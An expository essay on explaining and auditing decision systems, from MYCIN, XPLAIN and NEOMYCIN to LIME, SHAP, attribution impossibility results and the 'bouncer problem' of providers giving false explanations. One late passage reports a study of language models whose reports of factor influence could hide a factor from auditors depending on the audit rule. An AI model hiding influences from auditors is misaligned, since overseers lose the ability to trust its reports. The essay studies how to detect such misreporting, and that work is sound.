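*Structural* knowledge classifies the things that the rule mentions. Steroids are among the factors that make a patient a compromised host, and the three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's knowledge base lacked even the simplest facts of this sort, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

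*Strategic* knowledge explains why a doctor would think about steroids at this point in a diagnosis. While listing possible causes, the doctor looks for facts that would make the list longer, such as a weakened immune system.

A student who asks "why steroids?" might want any of these. The support answer would not help someone who wanted to know how to approach the next patient, and the strategic answer would not convince someone who doubted that steroids were linked to *E. coli*.

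Structural knowledge also makes support knowledge easier to follow. Another rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*, which looks arbitrary until Clancey expands it:

low white cell count → leukopenia → immunosuppression → compromised host → infection by organisms already in the body → gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*

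Leukopenia is a shortage of white blood cells. The expansion goes from a laboratory value to a general idea about infection, and then to particular bacteria. Most of the explanation comes from the general idea, because the reader already understands it.

Clancey describes a program that applied this idea to MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

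Clancey argues against rewriting MYCIN's rules to reason through the sequence, even though it explains them well, because doctors can't directly confirm many of its steps. They often infer from the diagnosis how an organism entered the body, so they can't also use that to reach the diagnosis. In Clancey's view, causal knowledge is mostly useful for explaining an unusual symptom or checking that a finished diagnosis fits together. If so, a causal justification can be correct and still misdescribe how the program or the doctor reached the answer.

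### Why did MYCIN ask about alcoholism before steroids?

MYCIN also had trouble explaining the order in which it worked. Its interpreter tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered each rule. It therefore tried the alcoholic rule (535), which links alcoholism to two possible causes of meningitis, before the steroids rule (543). *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the same work, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

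An explanation system could easily have given a better-sounding reason for the order of those two rules, such as that alcoholism is more common than steroid treatment, but that reason would have been false. No amount of medical knowledge could have given MYCIN a true medical reason, because the order had no medical basis.

The order of conditions within a rule was different, because the author of the rule had chosen it. The alcoholic rule has five conditions:

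1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference, but MYCIN checked them from the top and stopped when one failed. Putting age before alcoholism therefore kept it from asking whether a small child drank. Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause, which is there to prevent a pointless question. The alcoholism condition is the evidence, but both look the same in the rule.

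The first three conditions set the context and also made MYCIN establish that the infection was meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial. The rule's author was moving from the general to the specific. Clancey found the same pattern when he traced the order in which MYCIN settled its goals across the whole rule set. The program first decided whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis or one of two other kinds. Later it decided whether the meningitis was bacterial, and then which bacteria the treatment should cover.

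MYCIN followed a sensible plan that appeared nowhere in its knowledge base. Whoever wrote the rules could have put the conditions in that order deliberately or by luck. The rules therefore support the explanation that MYCIN checked for meningitis first because that condition comes first, but not the explanation that it works from general categories to specific ones on purpose.

### NEOMYCIN: strategy as something the program runs

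One of Davis's rules about rules, or metarules, applied to patients with a pelvic abscess. It gave suggestive evidence (.4) for trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. The metarule puts the rules in a deliberate order but, like the tetracycline rule, fails to give the reason. Clancey says the reason combines a general principle, to consider common causes first, with the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae are the more likely cause of pelvic infections.

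*NEOMYCIN*, by Clancey and Letsinger, describes the system of that name, a reworking of MYCIN for teaching. Its diagnostic strategy is written as metarules that contain no medical details. These metarules belong to tasks, such as grouping and refining the possible diagnoses. The system stores the causal rules, the facts about the world and the structure of the problem separately.

One metarule reads, "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up "unusual causes" in its structural knowledge and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. It adds them to its list of hypotheses and pursues each in turn. A low white cell count would be relevant to gram-negative rods, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a doctor would.

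NEOMYCIN runs from its metarules, so an explanation system that reads them can give a true process explanation of the strategy. For example, it can report that the program asked about the patient's defences because it was pursuing unusual causes. The order of the metarules is also recorded. The metarule about unusual causes comes after one about common causes, and a mark shows that this order is deliberate. Clancey adds that the metarules have their own justifications, which refer to the nature of the search and the abilities of whoever carries it out.

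The developers got this explanation by changing how MYCIN reasoned, so that there was a strategy to report, rather than by adding a better commentary. The people who originally wrote the rules had to spend many hours helping to work out what each condition was for, partly because meanings had drifted. "Significance", for example, had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. MYCIN could perform well with such a vague term, but the term was hard for anyone to explain.

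### The digitalis program

William Swartout instead recorded the reason for each step of a program when the step was written. He tested this approach on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis drugs strengthen and steady the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. Some patients are more sensitive than others, so the program reduced the dose when it found signs of sensitivity.

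In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not have answered, so Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that could translate its own code into English. When a doctor asked why it needed the blood calcium level, the program answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. A fuller description stated that the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. These statements were true, but none explained why calcium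 matters. The translation also included bookkeeping that would only puzzle a doctor, such as adding a condition to a list of "reasons of reduction".

Swartout compares the missing knowledge to knowing what baking powder is for. A cook can bake a good cake by following a recipe without knowing this, though whoever wrote the recipe may have known. Likewise, the programmers used medical reasoning to write the digitalis program, but the code did not include that reasoning.

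Swartout's system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the program itself and recorded how it did so. It started from a *domain model*, which holds facts, mostly about what causes what, and a set of *domain principles*, which are general methods for getting things done. An automatic programmer, which Swartout calls the writer, combines them to break the broad goal "administer digitalis" into smaller and smaller goals until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out. The resulting tree of goals is the *refinement structure*.

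The check on potassium shows how this works. The domain model contains these causal links:

- Low potassium increases the heart's *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker.
- High calcium also increases automaticity.
- So does a higher dose of digitalis.
- Increased automaticity may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

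One domain principle gives the writer a way to anticipate a drug's toxicity. Its *domain rationale* is a pattern to look for in the model, in which a finding in the patient causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes. For each match, its *prototype method* is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise leave the dose alone. The principle does not refer to digitalis or potassium.

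The writer searches the domain model for the pattern and finds it twice, once for low potassium and once for high calcium. It makes two copies of the method, fills in the blanks and places both under the goal of anticipating toxicity. Each copy then creates smaller goals, such as finding out whether potassium is low.

The writer must also decide whether the program should reduce the dose once or twice for a patient who has both problems. With digitalis, each problem calls for its own reduction, so the writer connects the two pieces of code in series, and the second reduces a dose that the first has already reduced. If each reduction took off a quarter, the patient would receive 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of the ordinary dose.

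When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN builds its reply from the refinement structure:

| Part of the reply | Where XPLAIN finds it |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity | The goal above this step |
| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and extra digitalis also increases automaticity | The domain rationale, filled in from the domain model |
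| So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose | The prototype method, filled in |

If the doctor then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply because it keeps track of what it has already explained. The reply states that high calcium also increases automaticity and compares the case with potassium. XPLAIN uses labels on the steps of each method to leave bookkeeping steps out of its explanations.

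### What XPLAIN's derivation can and cannot support

The writer finishes its work before a doctor uses the digitalis program. The running program compares a number with a limit and adjusts a dose, without reasoning about automaticity. The middle part of XPLAIN's reply is therefore both a justification of the step and a process explanation of how the step got into the program. It does not describe what the program computed for this patient.

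This kind of explanation is still much better than canned text because it depends on the same knowledge that produced the code. If someone removed the link between potassium and automaticity from the domain model and ran the writer again, the pattern would no longer match, and both the check and its justification would disappear. Swartout first planned to write the derivation records by hand, but handwritten records, like any other comments, could have stopped matching the code as it changed.

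The need for an explicit reason also exposed some questionable medicine. The old program treated poor thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities to digitalis. Swartout came to think this was wrong, because they tend to slow the removal of the drug through the kidneys and do not make the heart more sensitive to it. The old code simply listed both among the things to check. XPLAIN would include a factor in this check only if the model contained a causal path that matched the pattern.

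XPLAIN could not check whether its causal links were true. If an expert had entered a false one, its program writer would have produced a wrong check and a matching justification. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. Judged only from inside the program, the false justification would still meet that definition. But a doctor who knew the link was false could object after reading the justification, and could not have done so from the statement "I am checking sensitivity due to calcium" alone.

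The Explainable Expert Systems project extended this approach. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris argues that conventional systems lack justifications partly because their builders turn general knowledge into specific rules in their heads and write down only the rules, without recording how they derived them. The project's framework records two ways of getting from a general principle to a specific action. In *specialisation*, it fills in a general term with a specific one, as XPLAIN did with potassium. In *reformulation*, it replaces a goal for which it has no plan with an equivalent goal or set of goals.

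The project's main example is an adviser for people who program in LISP. A conventional version would have had a rule such as "replace SETQ with SETF", two commands that store a value. The framework instead starts from a general plan for improving any characteristic of a program, which is to apply changes that improve it. Because the domain model lists maintainability as a characteristic, the framework narrows the plan to changes that improve maintainability. The model defines these as changes that replace a less general command with a more general one, and SETF works on more kinds of variable than SETQ. The adviser can then give SETF's greater generality, and its benefit to maintainability, as the reason for the change.

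Paris admits that some programmers would disagree that the change makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that seeing the rationale matters most to these programmers. They can see that the advice depends on equating "more general" with "easier to maintain", and reject that step. According to Moore and Paris, developers also used the framework for systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for one that helped doctors choose treatment in cardiac intensive care.

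Few others adopted it. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues suggest in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers found the extra knowledge a burden, since the system could reason without it. Lacave and Diez (2004) report in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that most expert systems by then explained themselves even less well than MYCIN.

### Must an explanation follow the reasoning?

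NEOMYCIN generates explanations from the knowledge it runs on, and XPLAIN from the knowledge used to produce the program's code. Their explanations therefore have fidelity, which Moore and Paris thought was necessary for users to trust an explanation.

Wick and Thompson (1989) thought explanations were poor partly because they followed the reasoning so closely. They argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add information to support the result, and that constructing one is a complex problem in its own right. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the *line of reasoning*, which the expert system followed, from the *line of explanation*, which a separate process constructs afterwards. If the reasoning is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation can present a simpler method of reaching the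 same answer.

Their prototype, REX, still drew partly on the expert system's reasoning. According to Lacave and Diez, the expert system passes on clues about how it reached its answer, and a filter decides which of them to use. REX then searches its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that connect and justify the clues, and another component puts the result into English.

Wick defends the method partly by comparison with people. Experts often can't remember exactly how they solved a problem, so they combine what they do remember with other material, such as textbook knowledge. Wick suggests that drawing on other material may be one reason human explanations are so good. Nisbett and Wilson, however, argued that when people explain their own reasoning in a similar way, they are right only by luck.

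Suppose a patient has both low potassium and high calcium, and a fault in a digitalis program makes it skip the potassium check. The program reduces the dose once, for calcium, when it should have reduced it twice. A reconstructive explainer receives the patient's data and the reduced dose, but no record of which checks ran. It might report that a lower dose is appropriate because low potassium makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. This is medically sound and justifies giving less than the ordinary dose, but it is a false account of what the program did, and it would reassure the doctor about the check the program skipped. A report that followed the trace would mention only calcium, and the doctor might notice the omission.

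A reconstructive explanation can therefore justify the answer, provided that its medical knowledge is right. It can also correctly report that the reasoner used the elements that appear in the clues. Wick calls the connections between those elements "plausible connections", and unless the clues rule out every other route to the answer, the explainer doesn't know enough to say that the program followed them. Without such clues, "this dose is appropriate because" would be accurate wording, but "the program chose this dose because" would not.

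A trace-based explanation can accurately show which steps the program took, even if those steps were foolish. XPLAIN's derivation also supports a claim about why those steps are in the program. But no record of the program's workings can establish the facts about the heart that determine whether its advice is good.

Which of these a user needs depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a fault and a patient challenging a decision both need the actual steps. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug may care more about whether there are good reasons for the dose, regardless of where they came from. Wick's position is strongest in the doctor's case. Wick also proposes using reconstruction to check the reasoner, since trying to justify a learned rule might reveal exceptions that the learning system missed. This is a good idea as long as the attempt can fail, but a process that already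 has the answer and can choose any plausible path to it may succeed too often to be much of a test.

Barzilay and colleagues objected to reconstruction on practical grounds, because the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has already done. In their own program, which advised on computer security, the expert system filled in a second set of concepts while it reasoned, and the explanations came from those. This ties the explanation to the run without forcing it to use the reasoner's categories, but the translation loses information. In the reasoner, "prevents" linked five things: a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage, and other damage that would cancel the defence. In the explanation, it linked only the defence and the damage. A user could therefore read, correctly, that a measure prevents illegal access, but not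 see the conditions under which it does.

### What persuaded the auditors

Asking users would settle much of this dispute if they could recognise a valid explanation. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes towards the system most.

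The result fits Clancey's experience with students and Swartout's with doctors, who also wanted to know why a step was reasonable. But the study was small and took place in a laboratory. In *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, Arnold, Herbert and colleagues later criticised the earlier research for relying on simulated systems.

Even a large study of the same design would measure how persuasive a justification is, not whether it is true, because the same text would have had the same effect on the auditors wherever it came from. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which is where users are least likely to notice that a convincing justification is wrong.

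The finding also gives developers an awkward incentive. A justification can consist entirely of statements about auditing, so it needs less information about what the program did than the other two types. A developer who wanted only to increase acceptance could write good justifications and leave out the program's reasoning.

### Clancey's second thoughts

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, written ten years after the study of MYCIN's rules, Clancey (1993) calls a justification a *design rationale*, an argument that people make about a representation they have built. He no longer thinks of it as an objective record of why a rule is correct. People can make any number of such arguments for or against a rule, and which ones seem good depends on how people are using the rule at the time. A useful rationale would therefore record what was wrong with the previous version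 and what the change was meant to fix.

In the 1983 text, MYCIN's tetracycline rule applies to patients under 8, but when Clancey quotes it in 1993, the age is 7. The causal chain about bones and teeth fits both versions equally well, so it explains why there should be some age limit but not why MYCIN used the one it did. To justify 8 over 7, someone would have to know what evidence or experience led the experts to choose that age.

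Clancey also withdrew some of the earlier language about knowledge. In the 1970s, Clancey had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Clancey also came to see the drift in the meaning of terms such as "significance" as something that happens whenever people extend a representation, rather than a fault that better design could prevent.

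The division into strategy, structure and support remained, but Clancey now preferred to call NEOMYCIN's strategy "domain-general" rather than "domain-independent", because the metarules use variables that stand for medical terms. Making strategy more explicit can make it harder to use. A metarule such as "generalise questions" is easy to apply. If developers replace it with the reasons for following it, for example that the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare, the program has to find out whether the doctor is in a hurry and how rare the finding is. It may then fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

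In hindsight, Clancey would have given the medical students MYCIN itself before building GUIDON, along with some cases that it handled well. Clancey would then have challenged them to find new cases in the clinic that it couldn't handle and to explain why it had failed.

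## What can be explained or checked from inputs and outputs alone?

Clancey and Swartout could rebuild the programs they wanted to explain. An explanation system with only black-box access cannot even read the program, so it has to work from the program's answers.

If the program does not change between queries, each query establishes exactly what the program outputs for one input. Four queries covered every possible input to the lender's program, but a program with 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take 12 days, and with 40 features it would take almost 35 years. Even a full set of outputs would not show which steps the program ran, as with the lender's two trees.

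An auditor who cannot test every input can take a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 300 applicants at random from those with high incomes and no past default, and the program approves them all. A program that refused 1 per cent of this group would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of approving all 300. The auditor can therefore report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the refusal rate is below 1 per cent. A program with a thousand features would not require a larger sample. But the result applies only to the sampled group, and the sample would probably miss a rule that refuses one such applicant in 100,000.

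### LIME fits a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a way to turn queries into an explanation of a single answer. Their method, LIME, imitates the model near one case with a formula simple enough to read. For a model that classifies emails, it works as follows:

1. LIME represents the email by the presence or absence of each word.
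2. It makes many variations of the email by deleting words at random.
3. It queries the model on each variation.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from the original.
5. It fits a linear formula that uses only a few of the words, and reports the number that the formula attaches to each.

If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a variation *z*, *g*(*z*) is the formula's output and π(*z*) is the weight, the fit makes this sum as small as it can:

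Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts it had not seen in training, but in the example they examined, LIME gave the largest weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the "Atheism" class. LIME found the program's dependence on these words using only queries. Explaining where the dependence came from required the training data, and recognising it as a fault required a person who knew that the words have nothing to do with religion.

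To explain a decision about a text, LIME needs no data other than the text, because it creates variations by deleting words. For a table of numbers, someone has to decide how far to vary each feature. A change of 10 is tiny for an income but large for an age, so people usually measure how much each feature varies in a set of records. Someone must also choose how quickly the weights fall with distance and how many features the formula may use, and these choices can change the explanation.

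The formula may also fit badly. No linear formula reproduces the lender's policy, because each feature matters only when the other is present. If all four inputs have equal weight, the best fit gives the approved applicant a score of 0.75 instead of 1, and gives an applicant with neither feature −0.25 instead of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any linear formula to fit, even close to the case. The explanation's terms can also be unable to express what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation that can only point to patches of the image cannot identify the tone as the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variations and giving the user that figure. Including the figure makes the explanation a statistical statement about a stated region, which black-box access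 can support.

### Shapley values and the problem of missing features

A *feature attribution* is a set of numbers that divides the credit for one output among the input features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed using Shapley values, a game-theoretic way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Their methods for computing these values are known as SHAP.

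A feature's Shapley value is based on how much the best guess at the model's output changes when that feature is revealed. Before any of an applicant's features are known, the best guess is the model's average output over all applicants. Each new feature moves the guess, and once all of them are known, it equals the model's actual output. How far a feature moves the guess may depend on which others are already known, so its Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders of revealing the features.

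Let *v*(*S*) be the expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known, and let *M* be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output.

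Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given definition of a missing feature, only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the credits must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the explanation system has to fill in the unknown features to calculate *v*(*S*). It can draw their values *independently* of the known ones, as if the features were unrelated, or *conditionally*, from cases that share the known values.

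The choice can decide whether a feature gets any credit. Take a second lender whose program approves everyone with a high income and ignores home ownership. Half of its past applicants have high incomes, and those are exactly the ones who own their homes. For an applicant who has both:

| Filling in | Nothing known | Income known | Home known | Both known | Credit to income | Credit to home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
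| Independent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional method gives home ownership half the credit because it reveals a person's income, even though the program never reads whether someone owns a home. The independent method gives home ownership no credit, but to get that result it has to query the program about homeowners with low incomes, and there are none in the lender's records.

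A program that approves all homeowners and ignores income would give every past applicant the same decision as the original program. The conditional credits would stay at 0.25 each, but the independent method would give all the credit to home ownership. That method distinguishes the two programs only by how they treat people who may not exist. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when two features always move together in the data, someone can change a model's independent attributions without changing any real decision, by altering its answers on inputs that never occur.

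Both methods need the model and data about the population. For independent filling-in, a sample of past cases is enough. Conditional filling-in also requires information about how the features vary together, and with 30 features, many combinations of known values will match few records or none. Someone then has to estimate the missing probabilities, and errors in those estimates cause errors in the credits.

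The formula also has a term for every set of features, so calculating it exactly is slow. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the result by fitting a linear formula to the model's answers, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. TreeSHAP speeds up the calculation by using the structure of decision trees. But an explanation system that only queries the lender's two trees, using the same data for both, gives them the same credits.

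### When attributions are no better than guessing

A person who reads that income contributed +0.3 to a score may expect a higher income to raise the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such an inference can be no more reliable than a guess. Their theorem applies when an attribution method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich:

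- **Complete:** the credits always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some set of baseline cases.
- **Linear:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.
- **Rich:** the models the user considers possible include ones that behave in any given way near the case and follow simple straight-line pieces further away.

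Both SHAP and integrated gradients (a method for neural networks) meet the first two conditions. Neural networks of ordinary size are rich enough to meet the third. The feature must also take many values, and some baseline cases must lie outside the range the user is asking about.

The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly, for example whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score. The user applies a rule to the attribution, such as "a positive credit means that the score rises". For each of the two answers, Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the rule is right in the worst case. The two success rates add up to at most 1 for any rule, the same total a coin toss achieves.

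The reason is easiest to see when a model scores applicants on income alone. If it gives one applicant 0.6, completeness fixes the credit for income at 0.6 minus the average score. If the average is 0.6, the credit is zero, and if the average is 0.1, the credit is 0.5. Someone could produce either average by changing the scores of people with very different incomes, without changing how the model behaves around this applicant. A model whose score rises with income at this point can therefore receive the same credit as one whose score falls, and nobody can tell them apart from the credit alone. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features can add nothing to the score.

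So a credit of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that assumed otherwise, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models to see whether the bad cases in their worst-case theorem were rare in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attributions whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

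Direct queries can do better because they test the model in the range that the question is about. To find out whether the output changes when a feature moves by up to δ, someone can try random values in that range. This works if there is a limit *L* on how steeply the output can change, so that a change cannot hide in an extremely narrow spike. If the output does change by at least ε, the theorem gives the probability that *n* queries detect it as at least

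1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a change that isn't there. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, each query has a 40 per cent chance of finding the change, so five queries find it with a probability of 92 per cent. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries. The same limit on steepness does not rescue the attributions, because they still depend on the model's behaviour far from the case.

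The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong, because a value can be exactly right as an average and still not answer the user's question. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer, or the original lender's program, whose features have only two values each. For extremely small changes, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) is reliable even though Shapley values are not. Attributions may also be useful to someone who knows more about the model, for example, that it is simple.

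### What a recipient can conclude

The recipient of an explanation often can't query the model. Günther and colleagues work out what the recipient could conclude from an honest, exactly calculated explanation. They start with every model the recipient considers possible and keep those that would have given the same answer. From these, they keep only the models that would also have given the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this second step rules out some pattern of answers on other cases. This is close to the support test, but it uses the recipient's knowledge instead of the explanation system's.

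Shapley values are not informative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of other applicants in separate, tiny leaves and give them any answers without changing this applicant's Shapley values. If the recipient also knows that the tree has at most five levels, and therefore at most 32 leaves, the same values do rule out some possibilities.

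The result also covers statements such as "With an income of £41,000, we would have approved you." The recipient can't tell from this whether the program would refuse someone who earns £41,500. The statement becomes informative if the lender guarantees that £41,000 is the closest income to the applicant's own at which the decision changes. An applicant who earns £38,000 can then conclude that every income in between would also have led to a refusal. In practice, programs that search for such alternatives usually find a nearby one, with no guarantee that it is the nearest.

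Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation of these kinds is uninformative, so is any finite number of them. The proof covers only what a recipient can conclude with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable. They also accept that an uninformative explanation can give a developer a useful hint to test. An applicant deciding whether to challenge a refusal usually has no way to test it.

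### The bouncer problem

The discussion so far assumes that the explanation is honest. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a provider that lies, and compares it to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but says it is because of their white shoes. Someone turned away can confirm that they are wearing white shoes and were refused entry, but not that the shoes were the reason.

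A lender could do the same thing automatically. Suppose it secretly requires only a high income from people under 60, but also requires a clean default record from older people. It refuses a 62-year-old who has a high income and a past default. To explain the refusal, the lender copies its decision tree, deletes the age test and keeps the branch that this applicant followed. The copy approves anyone with a high income and no past default, which is the policy of the lender in the earlier examples. The lender then gives the applicant an ordinary explanation, "We require a clean record, and you have a past default," even though it would have approved a 45-year-old with the same income and record.

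The applicant cannot detect this, because an honest lender with the ordinary policy would have given the same answer and the same explanation. The lender can also find a cover story easily. Le Merrer and Trédan show that, for any particular applicant, half of all possible programs that ignore the forbidden features would give the answer the lender wants to defend.

Comparing two applications can expose a false explanation. If two applicants differ only in age and get different answers, age affects the decision, whatever explanations the applicants receive. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an *incoherent pair*. One such pair is conclusive, but proving that none exists can require testing every possible input.

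They measured how hard these pairs are to find in data about 1,000 German bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and chose four features a bank might want to hide: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status, which count as one feature. They then gave each of 50 test customers the four features of each of the other 49, leaving everything else unchanged. The prediction changed in 4.25 per cent of cases on average. When they swapped only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27 per cent.

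Le Merrer and Trédan report that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding a changed prediction. If the pairs are independent, the standard calculation gives a smaller number, because

(1 − 0.0425)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

holds once *n* reaches 107. They present the result as evidence that detection is hard. That is true for a single rejected customer, and a bank could also block anyone who sends it so many applications. For a regulator with the power to demand answers, a few hundred queries would be a small job.

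A regulator with a limited budget still has to choose which features to vary. If it tests only the factors mentioned in the explanations, a provider can avoid a test by leaving a factor out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in language models that report how much each factor influenced an answer. Auditors check a report by changing a factor and seeing whether the answer changes. When the choice of checks depends on the report, even a scoring rule designed to reward honesty does not guarantee honest reports. Reserving a small part of the budget for checks chosen without using the report removes the incentive to hide a factor. The five language models tested did not reliably infer these incentives, but they followed them once the rules were explicit. In the lender's case, the regulator would vary age in some tests even if no explanation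 mentioned it.

### How many cases does an audit need?

Customers could also pool the answers and explanations they receive and check them against one another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. Their auditor receives random cases from the population, each with the model's answer and an explanation, but cannot choose the cases.

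They define a *local explanation* of a case *x* as a region *R* around *x* together with a simple classifier *g* that imitates the model *f* inside that region. For example, in the explanation "We approve almost everyone who earns over £40,000 and has no past default", *R* contains the people who fit that description, and *g* approves all of them. LIME roughly fits the definition, with a linear formula as *g*. Shapley values do not, because they have neither a region nor a classifier.

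The *local loss* is the probability that *g* is wrong about a random case from the region:

loss(*x*) = Pr[ *g*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*) | *x′* is in *R* ]

The *locality*, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region used in any explanation. A small λ means that at least one explanation covers very few people. The auditor chooses γ, a level of loss too high to accept, and tries to estimate how many explanations reach it.

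The lower bound on the number of cases holds for every auditing method. If γ is below 1/3 and the permitted error ε is below 1/48, there is always some model, with some set of explanations, for which an auditor who sees no more than

1 / (2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

cases gets the estimate wrong at least a third of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that succeeds with about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) cases, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

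If every region holds at least a twentieth of the population, and γ and ε are both 0.1, the second formula gives about 200,000 cases, which a large bank could supply. But accurate local explanations may need far smaller regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three nested spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a flat boundary. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much inside it for a flat boundary to separate them. If it is small enough for the boundary to be wrong less than a sixth of the time, it contains at most a fraction 3^(1 − *d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features.

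With 30 features, the share of cases in an explanation's region, λ, is about one in 69 trillion. An auditor can check an explanation only against other cases in its region, and a million random cases would have about a one in 69 million chance of including even one. With this λ and ε = 0.01, the lower bound shows that even 2 billion cases may not be enough.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed models for which an auditor cannot combine weak evidence from many regions, because a handful of cases from a region carries no information about whether the explanation for that region is accurate. An auditor who could choose the inputs would not have to wait for cases from the region, but would still need to know which of the region's inputs are realistic.

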